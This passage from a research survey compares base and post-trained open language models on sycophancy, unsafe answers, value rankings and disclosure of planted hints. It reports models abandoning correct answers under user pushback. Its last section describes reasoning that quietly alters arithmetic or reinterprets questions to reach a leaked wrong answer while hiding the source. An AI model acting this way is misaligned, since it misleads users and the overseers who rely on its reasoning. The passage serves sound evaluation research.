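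Later work on the same preference data weakens the case further. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) graded how strongly each response validated the user. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In Chatbot Arena, though, members of the public favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points even on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid.

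Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also directly compared base models with their assistants, using five model families. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fabricated earlier reply by the assistant. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong option with it. The Llama 3.1 base model did this 11 times and its assistant about 5,950 times. Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning largely shapes this susceptibility. The Qwen2.5 base model was an exception, with 5,580 cases against its assistant's 3,680. They note that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants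 to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and write part of it, which may have contributed.

Those figures are counts, and a model that answers fewer questions correctly without the cue has fewer chances to be misled. The paper also gives rates for OLMo 2, and the difference is still large. Among questions the model answered correctly without the cue, it followed the cue 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% after SFT.

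### Gap, push and flip

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) argues that part of the disagreement comes from measuring sycophancy by counting changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs its initial preference, so the count doesn't separate the suggestion's influence from the strength of that preference.

They tested 13 checkpoints of 7 to 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo 2 (base, SFT, DPO and Instruct), Llama 3.1 (base and Instruct), Tülu 3 (SFT, DPO and final, trained from the Llama 3.1 base), Qwen2.5 (base and Instruct) and Mistral (base and Instruct). The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets, which were MMLU (57 academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science questions), TruthfulQA and a set from Sharma and colleagues. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and they read the model's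 next-token probabilities for the option letters. They then added one sentence before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probabilities again. They used 40 templates for this sentence, varying the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the force of the claim. They ran each template once with the correct option and once with a fixed wrong option.

Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer to the bare question and $x$ the option named in the suggestion $s$. Write $p_0$ for the probabilities without the suggestion and $p(\cdot\mid s)$ for those with it. The *gap* is the lead of the model's own answer over the named option, before and after the suggestion:

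$$\text{gap}_0=\log p_0(\hat a)-\log p_0(x),\qquad \text{gap}(s)=\log p(\hat a\mid s)-\log p(x\mid s)$$

The *push* is the part of the lead that the suggestion removed:

$$\text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}(s)$$

A *flip* occurs when $x$ becomes the most probable option. This makes $x$ at least as probable as $\hat a$, so $\text{gap}(s)\le 0$ and the push must be at least as large as the initial gap ($\text{push}\ge\text{gap}_0$). A push this large does not guarantee a flip, because a third option may overtake both $x$ and $\hat a$.

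An invented example shows how a flip rate can mislead. Gaps and pushes are in nats, and no third option is in contention.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the suggestion | 1 | 6 |
| Odds for its own answer, before | 2.7 to 1 | 403 to 1 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.5 | 3 |
| Odds for its own answer, after | 0.6 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion moved the assistant twice as far as it moved the base model, but only the base model changed its answer, so a researcher who counted changed answers would call the assistant more resistant.

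In the measured models, post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's first choice over its second by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed far less, by a few points on three datasets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. The released assistants typically gave their chosen option a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share of questions they got right. A large lead protects wrong answers from correction as much as it protects right answers from bad suggestions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (Yao et al., 2026), which compares base and instruction-tuned models in six families, likewise found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer rather than harder to move.

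To compare models fairly, the team took the questions each model answered correctly without help and sorted them into fifths by the size of the gap. Within each model, the gap grew several-fold from the lowest fifth to the highest, while the push of "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three. The flip rate therefore fell steeply as the gap grew, and a model's overall flip rate mostly reflected how large its gaps were.

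### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues next ranked the suggestions by their average push on questions where the model was right and the suggestion wrong. They picked ten comparisons between suggestions, such as "I insist" against a hedged guess, or a professor's statement against that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. They then checked whether each base model and its released descendant agreed on which suggestion moved the model more. The two agreed in 196 of 200 cases, spanning five lineages, four datasets and the ten comparisons. On seven of the comparisons, they agreed in every lineage and dataset. Every base model already responded to a claim in the prompt, and more strongly to some sources than to others.

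The figure of 196 covers only direction, and only for ten comparisons that the team chose because its argument relied on them. Post-training did reorder the middle of the ranking. The 200 cases are also not fully independent, because two of the five lineages share the Llama 3.1 base model.

The effect in base models is modest. A sentence that names an option without endorsing it, "One of the listed options is X", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added about one nat to the effect of this bare mention. A claim from a stranger whom the prompt described as nearly always wrong had about the same effect as the mention. Base models therefore did not discount an unreliable source, but after post-training, models in every lineage discounted it slightly. Post-training also raised the extra weight given to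 a professor or the user to between two and four nats in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it near the base model's level in the Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 assistants.

It is also unclear whether this counts as sycophancy in a base model. If a document opens with a professor's claim that the answer is B and ends with "Answer:", B is a reasonable continuation. A model trained only to continue text can learn to use such claims as evidence without any tendency to please the reader.

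These results fit those of Gupta and colleagues in one respect. As well as counting answers, they trained probes on the base models' internal activations to distinguish questions where the assistant later followed the cue from those where it resisted. They also ran the probes on the questions without the cue, because the probes might only be detecting which questions were harder. Only the explicit suggestion made a clear difference. The probe's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random followed case above a random resisted one) was 0.17 higher with that cue than without it, compared with an average difference of 0.03 for five other cues.

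The two papers also conflict on flip rates. After post-training, models flipped less often than their base models in the single-turn test by Yao and colleagues, and far more often in the one by Gupta and colleagues. The distinction between push and flip rate, which Yao and colleagues use to present the findings as compatible, does not explain why the flip rates themselves move in opposite directions. Differences in the prompts may explain the conflict. Gupta and colleagues mostly used cues other than a user's suggestion, and took the most probable of sixteen letters, A to P, as the answer. A and I are also common first words of a sentence, so a base model about to write prose could be recorded as choosing one of them, and the question would usually be excluded as one the model could not answer. That could lower the count of flips, but not the 5.3% rate for OLMo 2, which covers only questions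 the model got right. Someone would have to run both sets of prompts through one pipeline to settle this.

### Giving up a correct answer in conversation

In the second half of the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the user applies the pressure after the model has answered. The user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative answer, and the model answers again. All models, including the base models, received these exchanges in a chat template.

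The base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers in every fifth of the firmness ranking, except the two loosest fifths for the Qwen2.5 base model. In the firmest fifth, they abandoned almost none. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their loosely held correct answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even in the firmest fifth, the assistants abandoned between 6% and 52%. Where a base model was available for comparison, its post-trained versions abandoned answers more often at every level of firmness, except that Mistral Instruct fell to its base model's level on its firmest answers.

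This contrast rests on three base models. Yao and colleagues excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the comparison lacks a base model for the only lineage with a separate checkpoint for every stage. The base models also did worse on the two-option questions in the set from Sharma and colleagues. This may be because objecting to one of two options implicitly recommends the other.

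The results change when the user names an alternative answer. If the second message was "I think the answer is X", the post-trained models switched to X on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. For most of them, firmness did little to prevent switching, and OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers at every stage. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception. It switched on about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisted better than its base model. Among the base models, Mistral's kept its firm answers, while Llama 3.1's switched about half the time regardless of firmness. The claim that base models keep their answers therefore applies to a bare objection, but not to every form of disagreement.

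Base models did worse in other measurements, even when faced with only a bare objection. According to Yao and colleagues, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way about half the time, though those models were smaller and the prompts were different. The paper links such changes of answer to a few attention heads in the middle layers.

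The stage checkpoints also don't trace the behaviour to a single stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, the SFT model gave way to the bare objection most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage from SFT to DPO to Instruct. Yao and colleagues also cite Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the behaviour grows mainly during preference training. However, the behaviour was already present after SFT in both lineages that Yao and colleagues could follow stage by stage.

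### What a single token leaves out

All these measurements rely on one token, the answer letter. Yao and colleagues let the models continue writing and found that the first letter written matched the most probable letter in at least 98.5% of cases for nearly every checkpoint, and that models rarely named a letter and then argued against it. This confirms that the token captures a model's immediate answer, but the model might conclude something else after a paragraph of reasoning, and many current assistants reason before they answer. A pilot by Gupta and colleagues suggests that results may differ with reasoning. When models reasoned in writing, the internal pattern that predicted sycophantic answers was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one found for immediate answers.

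Single-letter answers also cannot show flattery. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) had models write out their responses and used other language models as judges. They tested every main stage of three families: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a small open model. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer under a series of rebuttals. The opinion test reuses questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as emotional validation or failing to challenge the assumptions in a user's request for advice. The table gives the reported percentage of sycophantic responses.

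| Test | Family | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
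| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rises in social sycophancy came with SFT. This is good evidence that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy in these families, though many of the responses in their SFT data came from other developers' assistants, which were also preference-trained.

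Yang and colleagues also stress that the SFT models' scores are at least 92% of the preference-trained models' and at least 85% of the final models'. On the opinion test, these ratios somewhat overstate how much of the later models' sycophancy is already present after SFT, because a model that ignored the user would score 50. The Olmo 3 SFT model scored 29.6 points above 50, about two thirds of the final model's 43.5. Most of the remaining increase came with RLVR, a stage in which few people had looked for sycophancy.

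The SycEval rows seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, since here the base models abandon correct answers most often. A possible explanation is that base models yield to arguments and assertions but not to bare displeasure. SycEval's rebuttals escalate from simple disagreement to claims of authority, then reasons, then citations, which give a model that treats text in its context as evidence much more to respond to than "Are you sure?" does. Llama 3.1, the only base model in both studies, gave way on 59.0% of SycEval's rebuttals and on about half of the questions when Yao and colleagues named an alternative. These figures are close, although the questions and scoring differ. Of the two follow-up messages that Yao and colleagues sent, the one naming an alternative made the Llama 3.1 base model give up far more answers, which supports this explanation. The results for Mistral's base model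 support it less, since that model kept its firm answers against both messages, but neither message offered reasons or citations.

SmolLM3's SycEval score fell from 65.9 in the base model to 24.5 after mid-training, rose to 53.4 after SFT, and then fell to 42.6 at the last checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would show the overall fall but miss the rise during SFT.

### Making the test fair to a base model

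Some of these contradictions probably arise because it is hard to give a base model and an assistant the same test. Four problems recur, and the usual fix for each can distort the result.

**Prompt format.** As the Olmo 3 example showed, no single format gives a base model and its assistant equal conditions, but with separate formats the prompts differ as well as the weights. Gupta and colleagues used identical prompts. Yao and colleagues ran every checkpoint in both formats, which shows how much the choice matters. The chat template changed the base models' typical gap by less than half a nat, except for Llama 3.1's, which fell by up to 1.3. No suggestion's push changed by more than 1.3 nats. Only one or two nats separate the strongest suggestion from the weakest in a base model, so a change of that size is not negligible, but the ranking of suggestions stayed similar for three of the four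 base models. The Qwen2.5 base model's ranking was the least stable, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 between the formats, where 1 would mean an identical order.

The Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 assistants were about as firm without the template as with it, so their firmness comes from the weights. Mistral Instruct's gap was 5 to 8 nats in plain text and 14 to 16 in the template, so much of its apparent firmness depends on the format. In a third format, the team labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" in ordinary words for the OLMo 2 base model. In plain text, the user had swayed this model more than the professor had, and the labels reversed that order. A base model's deference to the user thus depends partly on whether the prompt presents it as an assistant.

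Yao and colleagues included no worked examples in their prompts, and the OLMo 2 base model went off track in the second turn. Examples of complete exchanges might have prevented this, but they would also encourage the model to copy what the assistant does in them, whether that is standing by its answer or apologizing. Gupta and colleagues used mislabelled examples as one of their misleading cues because models pick up patterns from examples.

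Base models sometimes write another question or unrelated prose instead of an answer. Mistral's base model gave no letter in up to a tenth of cases on the four-option datasets. Yang and colleagues removed SycEval responses in which a model wrote its own questions, and for ELEPHANT they scored the base models both with and without incoherent responses. Reporting both scores is good practice because the choice can change the result. Suppose a base model receives 100 objections, gives a readable reply to 40, and changes its answer in 20 of those replies. The rate among readable replies is 50%. If the other 60 replies could all have gone either way, the true rate is anywhere between 20% and 80%.

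**Questions beyond the model's ability.** Researchers usually keep only the questions a model got right at first, since it can't abandon a correct answer it never gave. Some of those answers are lucky guesses. The OLMo 2 base model answered 56% of the MMLU questions correctly. If it knew some answers and guessed evenly among four options on the rest, about a quarter of its correct answers were guesses. For the Qwen2.5 base model, which scored 71%, the share would be about one in seven. A model is likely to drop a guess when someone objects. Sorting by gap, as Yao and colleagues did, helps because guesses should mostly fall into the fifth with the smallest gaps. But the models are still compared on different questions, since each has its own set of correct answers.

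A model's ability can also distort opinion tests, because a model must work out which option matches the user's biography in order to agree with the user. Wei and colleagues mention that larger models may have looked more sycophantic because smaller ones failed to find the matching option.

To test the effect of size, Yao and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 14, 32 and 72 billion on MMLU only. The base models' gaps stayed between 2 and 5 nats at every size. In plain text the 70B Llama base model had a typical gap of 3.5, smaller than the 8B assistant's 5.0, so the assistants' firmness is not just a by-product of greater ability. The effect of a plain suggestion from the user did not shrink with size either. As size increased, the user's opinion lost weight relative to the professor's in both the Llama and Qwen2.5 base models, and in Qwen2.5 the professor's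 opinion came to outweigh the user's. This shift appears before any post-training, so pretraining at a larger scale seems to have produced it.

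## Measuring refusal, values and hint disclosure at each stage

Three studies from 2026 tested Olmo 3 at one checkpoint from each training stage. They measured how often the model helps with harmful requests, which values its answers favour, and whether it discloses using a leaked answer. In all three, DPO reversed part of a change that SFT had caused.

### Unsafe answers at twelve checkpoints

Latif and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested twelve 7B checkpoints: the base model, the SFT, DPO and final versions of both Think and Instruct, and the five RL-Zero models. The harmful requests came from two benchmarks. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories, but a loading error removed four of them. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, supplied another 1,200 requests on hazards such as weapons, privacy and self-harm. Each model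 gave one response per request, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked a response unsafe if it gave substantive help with the request.

A reasoning model's response contains a written trace and a final answer. The team's answer-level unsafe rate covers only the answer. With one response per request, it is

$$U_{\text{Ans}}=\frac{\sum_i a_i h_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if response $i$ contains a final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_i$ is 1 if the judge marks that answer unsafe. A response without an answer drops out of both sums. This is because a model that reaches its token limit while still thinking has not refused anything, and with more tokens it might have complied. The rule can matter a great deal: VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave 140 unsafe answers among 765 on AILuminate, a rate of 18.3%, which would drop to 11.7% if its 435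 missing answers counted as refusals. The Olmo 3 checkpoints have a recorded answer for every request, so the rule doesn't affect their rates, although the team's records do treat an empty output as a safe answer.

The table gives the results in percent. The last column shows how often the models fulfilled SORRY-Bench requests, according to the benchmark's own judge, a Mistral 7B model.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's judge |
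|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 55.4 |
| Think SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 |
| Think DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| Think, final | 7.6 | 15.3 | 34.6 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 14.2 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 24.9 |
| Instruct, final | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the base model came with SFT. DPO then made both branches less safe, on both benchmarks and according to both judges. On SORRY-Bench, RLVR reversed the decline fully in Think and partly in Instruct. On AILuminate, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers for Think but not for Instruct, whose final version gives about twice as many as its SFT checkpoint.

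Some of these differences rest on few answers. On SORRY-Bench, Instruct gave 13 unsafe answers after SFT, 23 after DPO and 17 in its final version. When the team retested the Instruct SFT checkpoint with the same settings, only 63% of its SORRY-Bench responses were identical to the earlier ones, and its unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. The final model's rate is also 3.9%, so SORRY-Bench gives no good evidence that the final model is less safe than the SFT checkpoint. AILuminate does give good evidence of this, because the SFT checkpoint's unsafe rate on the retest was 5.4%, still far below the final model's 9.8%.

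The rise at DPO is too large to be sampling noise. Assuming the requests are independent samples, the rise on AILuminate is about 4 standard errors for Instruct and 3 for Think. On SORRY-Bench, it is less than 2 standard errors in each branch when Claude judges the answers, but about 4 for Instruct and 3.5 for Think with the benchmark's own judge. The two judges disagree widely about how many answers are harmful, so the direction of a change is more reliable here than any single rate.

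The base model's 39.0% is not directly comparable with the other rows. The team gave the base model plain text to continue and gave the later checkpoints a chat template. Any continuation without substantive help counts as safe, including a list of similar questions or a stray forum post, so the other 61% of the base model's responses are not all refusals. SFT taught the model both to answer what the user asks, which by itself would produce more harmful help, and to refuse. The fall from 39.0% to 8.9% in Think SFT is the net result, so it probably understates how much refusal the model learned.

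Sampling settings can also change a measured rate more than a training stage does. The Instruct SFT checkpoint's AILuminate rate stayed between 5.2% and 6.4% at temperatures up to 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). At 1.3 it rose to 14.1%, a larger increase than the one at the DPO stage. Latif and colleagues used one setting for all twelve checkpoints, which avoids this problem within their study, but comparing studies that used different settings could easily mislead.

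### Reinforcement learning directly from the base model

The five RL-Zero models show how little the label "RL" reveals about safety.

| Training prompts | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| Code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| Mix of all domains | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| Instruction following | 10.3 | 13.9 |

The general-chat model is considerably less safe than the base model on both benchmarks, and SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 89.0% of its responses as fulfilling the request. A plausible reason is that training rewarded it for useful answers to ordinary requests, and no SFT stage had taught it to refuse harmful ones.

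The instruction-following model's low unsafe rate is harder to interpret, because it may reflect empty or irrelevant text rather than refusal. The model's training rewarded meeting exact constraints, such as a required number of words, and a response can do that without containing anything useful. The temperature experiment shows that unusable text can produce a low rate. At a temperature of 1.6, SORRY-Bench's judge found that the Instruct SFT checkpoint fulfilled none of the requests, because its output had degenerated. To tell refusal from incompetence, someone would have to read the instruction-following model's answers or also test it on harmless requests.

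### Other differences between Think and Instruct

The final Think model is less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues compared the two models' answers request by request. The gap is probably real, though on SORRY-Bench it narrowly misses the stricter significance threshold that corrects for the paper's six comparisons of this kind.

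The gap may not be due to reasoning alone, because the Olmo 3 branches also differ in their safety data. The same team did find that most Qwen3 models gave more unsafe answers with thinking switched on. The figures below come from the data tables that Ettinger and colleagues published.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts from safety collections | About 90,000 (4.0%) | About 110,000 (5.1%), after Think's SFT |
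| DPO prompts from safety collections | About 11,900 (5.9%) | About 26,700 (10.3%) |
| Main source of preference pairs | Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, both thinking | The same two models without thinking, plus pairs judged by a GPT model |
| Conversations with several turns in DPO | None | 10,000 |
| Limit on length differences in DPO pairs | None | 100 tokens, for chat and multi-turn pairs |

Because Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT, the Instruct model had been trained on about 200,000 examples from safety collections by the end of its SFT stage, more than twice as many as Think. Many of the prompts are probably the same, since both sets draw on the same three collections, but the responses differ. DeepSeek R1 wrote Think's safety responses, including reasoning traces. For Instruct, the team removed reasoning traces and replaced answers from older GPT models with answers from GPT-4.1.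 The extra refusal training could explain the whole gap without any contribution from reasoning.

Latif and colleagues also set different token limits, 12,000 for the Think models and 1,024 for the Instruct models, so a Think model had more room to work out a detailed harmful answer. The answer-level rate excludes Think's visible reasoning, so a response that works through a harmful plan and then refuses counts as safe. Counting all harmful text might show a larger gap.

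### Ranking 265 values

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), Sun, Conmy and Engels measured which values the 7B Instruct model's answers favoured at five checkpoints (base, Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and final). A value here is a consideration, such as respect for intellectual property or concern for a user's trauma, that shapes an answer to a question with no single correct reply.

They used an existing test of 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly sets two values against each other. Claude Opus 4 had written fourteen reference responses for every query, seven per value, ranging from strongly opposed (0) to strongly in favour (6). A judge model compared Olmo's response with these and scored it on both scales. The value with the higher score counted as the preferred one.

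To turn these contests into a ranking of all 265 values, the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rate players from the results of their games. It gives each value $v$ a score $s_v$ such that

$$P(v\text{ beats }w)=\sigma(s_v-s_w)$$

with $\sigma$ the same logistic function as in the reward-model loss. A value that leads another by 1 should win about 73% of their contests, and one that leads by 2 about 88%. Only differences between scores have a meaning, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. When a value falls in the ranking, the model has come to favour it less relative to the others. It may still express that value as often as before.

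Sun and colleagues found that safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They count "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" among these values and contrast them with "luxury", "goal orientation" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". Instruct SFT and DPO changed the ranking of values most, Think SFT changed it less, and the final RLVR stage changed it least.

They suggest that RLVR had little effect because its rewards came only from checking whether answers were correct. This explanation doesn't fit the recipe well, because Ettinger and colleagues also used judge-graded chat prompts in Instruct's RLVR stage. The stage may have changed values little for another reason, such as short training or earlier stages having already determined how the model answers such questions.

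### Refusal as a confound

Much of a ranking of 265 values may reflect only how readily the model refuses. In many queries, the response that most strongly favours a value is a refusal. Refusing to provide the full text of a copyrighted song scores high on intellectual property and low on creative enjoyment. Refusing to write a sexual story about a character of unclear age scores high on age-appropriateness and low on sexual freedom. If training makes the model refuse less, the scores for all four values change together, although the weight it gives to copyright or age may not have changed.

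To measure the problem, Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, which is the share of refusals among the reference responses most favourable to that value. They then checked how closely the value rankings of twelve commercial models followed these scores. The Claude models ranked values with high refusal scores near the top, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 ranked them near the bottom. For many of the twelve models, one could predict much of the ranking just from how readily the model refuses.

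The team therefore generated new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer and new reference responses that contained no refusals, so that no value could win simply because the model declined to help. The changes in ranking still followed the old refusal scores, though less closely. This suggests that training moves a broader group of cautious or permissive traits together, of which refusal is the most visible. The revised test may also have failed to remove refusal entirely, since a model can water down an answer or add warnings where it would once have declined.

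Sun and colleagues conclude that the fall in values at DPO comes mostly from a lower tendency to refuse. Their result and the rise in unsafe answers at the same checkpoint therefore largely reflect the same change.

### Predicting value changes from the training data

The DPO data are public, so the team also asked whether someone could have predicted the change before training. Their method needs only the SFT checkpoint and the preference pairs. For each pair, they record the model's internal activations on the preferred and the rejected response, and subtract one from the other. The average of these differences indicates the direction in which the data set as a whole would push the model:

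$$\bar d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i,y_i^+)-a(x_i,y_i^-)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the activations, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $x_i$, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The reference responses from the values test give each value a direction $u_v$ in the same space. The dot product $\bar d\cdot u_v$ is large when the preference data push towards the value, so sorting the values by it predicts which should gain most and which should lose most.

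For Olmo's DPO stage, the predicted and observed orders had a rank correlation of 0.741. In further experiments, 1% of a data set gave predictions similar to those from the full set, so the signal is spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in a few unusual pairs.

The 0.741 figure is less impressive given the refusal confound. Someone could also get much of the order right by guessing that DPO would make Olmo refuse less and sorting the values by their refusal scores. Sun and colleagues think their method is probably detecting this simpler trait. The method still has to find the direction of the change from the data, because that direction can't be inferred from the refusal scores alone.

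The method also predicts only an order, not how far the values will move. A positive dot product doesn't guarantee that the model will express a value more, because many data sets might align with all the value directions to some extent. The method worked less well for SFT, where a simple comparison of text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) did better. On a deliberately narrow set of faulty code examples, though, the embeddings did not predict a fall in some safety-related values that the activations partly predicted. The code prompts looked harmless, and an outside summary of their meaning didn't indicate what the model would learn from them.

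### Disclosure of planted hints

People who monitor a reasoning model rely on its written reasoning to show why it gave an answer. Dhoot (2026) tested how well the reasoning does this at four Olmo 3 checkpoints: base, SFT, DPO and final. He put a wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, inside a block of metadata that looked like a leaked answer key, next to a success rate of 0.73. He recorded how often the model gave the planted answer and, when it did, whether its reasoning concealed the hint's influence. He used Gemini 3 Flash for both judgements.

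The 100 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice set. Dhoot kept only questions the model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint, so that a wrong answer would usually mean the hint had worked. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, giving 2,000 responses per checkpoint.

| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the planted answer | About 1 in 10 | Almost twice as often as base | Slightly less often than SFT | Least often |
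| Conceals the hint when it does | Most often | 0.43 | Above 0.5 | About as often as DPO |

The base model, which has had no assistant training, has the highest concealment score, but Dhoot read the responses marked as concealment and found that the score comes almost entirely from their format. In 6% of them the model gave the planted letter with no reasoning, and in 9% it gave the letter first and some reasoning afterwards. In the other 85% it wrote tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question, without mentioning the metadata. The judge marked all these responses as concealment because they didn't mention the hint, but they contain no reasoning that could have disclosed it. The base model also received a different prompt, a document of worked solutions with three examples.

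The later checkpoints do reason about the question, so their scores are easier to compare. After SFT, the model often followed the hint but disclosed the conflict. In 49% of the responses that Dhoot examined, it worked out the right answer, said that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the metadata's answer instead. In another 13%, it presented following the hint as a kind of fatigue.

After DPO, this open doubt disappeared. In 42% of responses, the model quietly changed a constant, a sign or a step of arithmetic until its calculation led to the planted answer. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question so that the planted answer looked correct (some responses did both). When the final model gave the planted answer, it usually avoided mentioning that the answer was in the metadata and cited other details, such as the success rate. All of these percentages are rough estimates that Claude made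 from the transcripts and Dhoot checked against his own reading.

The concealment score counts only responses that follow the hint, so it can rise even if hidden influence doesn't become more common. After SFT, the model followed the hint in a little under 20% of responses and concealed it in 43% of those, or about 8% of all responses. The final model followed the hint less often than the base model did, which puts its rate below about 10%. It would have to conceal the hint in more than four fifths of those responses to reach the same 8%. The final model may therefore mislead readers less often overall than the SFT checkpoint, even though its responses that follow a hint are less likely to disclose it.

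Dhoot also made the models answer without written reasoning. Reasoning reduced the rate of what he calls unfaithful behaviour by 0.08 in the base model, 0.11 after SFT and 0.13 in the final model. After DPO, the rate was 0.02 higher with reasoning than without. He takes this to mean that the DPO checkpoint uses its reasoning to justify the hint. The transcripts support that reading, but the 0.02 difference is not statistically significant. On its own, it shows only that reasoning had no detectable benefit at this stage.

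The final model may also follow hints less often mainly because it is better at the questions, rather than because it is more honest or cautious. Dhoot chose questions to suit the base model's ability, and the later checkpoints are much better at such problems. As in the sycophancy tests by Yao and colleagues, a model that knows the right answer more reliably is less easily swayed, regardless of how it treats hints in general. A second test, with 60 questions from a set of graduate-level science problems called GPQA, gave a similar but noisier pattern, with hint-following again peaking after SFT and concealment again rising with DPO.

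### Whether safety improves from stage to stage

None of the three studies found a steady improvement across training stages. Unsafe answers became rarer with SFT and more common with DPO, safety-related values rose and then fell, and concealment of hints fell and then rose. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies tested Olmo 3. Latif and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also tested the same Instruct DPO checkpoint, so if chance made it unusually compliant, both studies' results would reflect that.

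The Think branch provides a partial check. Its DPO stage was a separate run on different pairs, and its unsafe rate also rose. But Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses in most of the pairs for both branches, so its responses are a likely cause of both increases. Dhoot identifies his checkpoints by stage but not by branch, so it is hard to tell how much his results overlap with the others.

The developers' own safety scores, on which higher is better, only partly agree with Latif and colleagues' results. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7B Think model improved at every stage, from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 at the end. The 7B Instruct model rose from 89.5 to 89.9 at DPO, then fell to 87.6 after RLVR. The 32B Think model also improved at every stage, while the 32B Instruct model's score fell at DPO. These scores come from different prompts and a different scoring method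 than Latif and colleagues used, and each 7B figure is an average of three runs. Latif and colleagues' figures have the advantage that two judges agree on the direction of the change. Still, the rise in unsafe answers at DPO evidently depends on the choice of harmful requests or on the scoring method.

Results from other models provide some support. Lu and colleagues saw refusal fall with DPO in their small models, and *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced one form of harmful compliance in OLMo 2 to its preference data. It is reasonable to expect that preference training on general-purpose data will often weaken refusals learned during SFT. The evidence doesn't show that this always happens, or that RLVR consistently restores those refusals.

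Different safety behaviours can also move in different directions at the same stage. SFT produced the largest fall in unsafe answers but, in Dhoot's test, almost doubled how often the model followed a wrong hint. A developer who judged safety by refusal alone would probably choose the Instruct SFT checkpoint, while one who wanted resistance to wrong hints would choose a final model.

### Preference data written by other models

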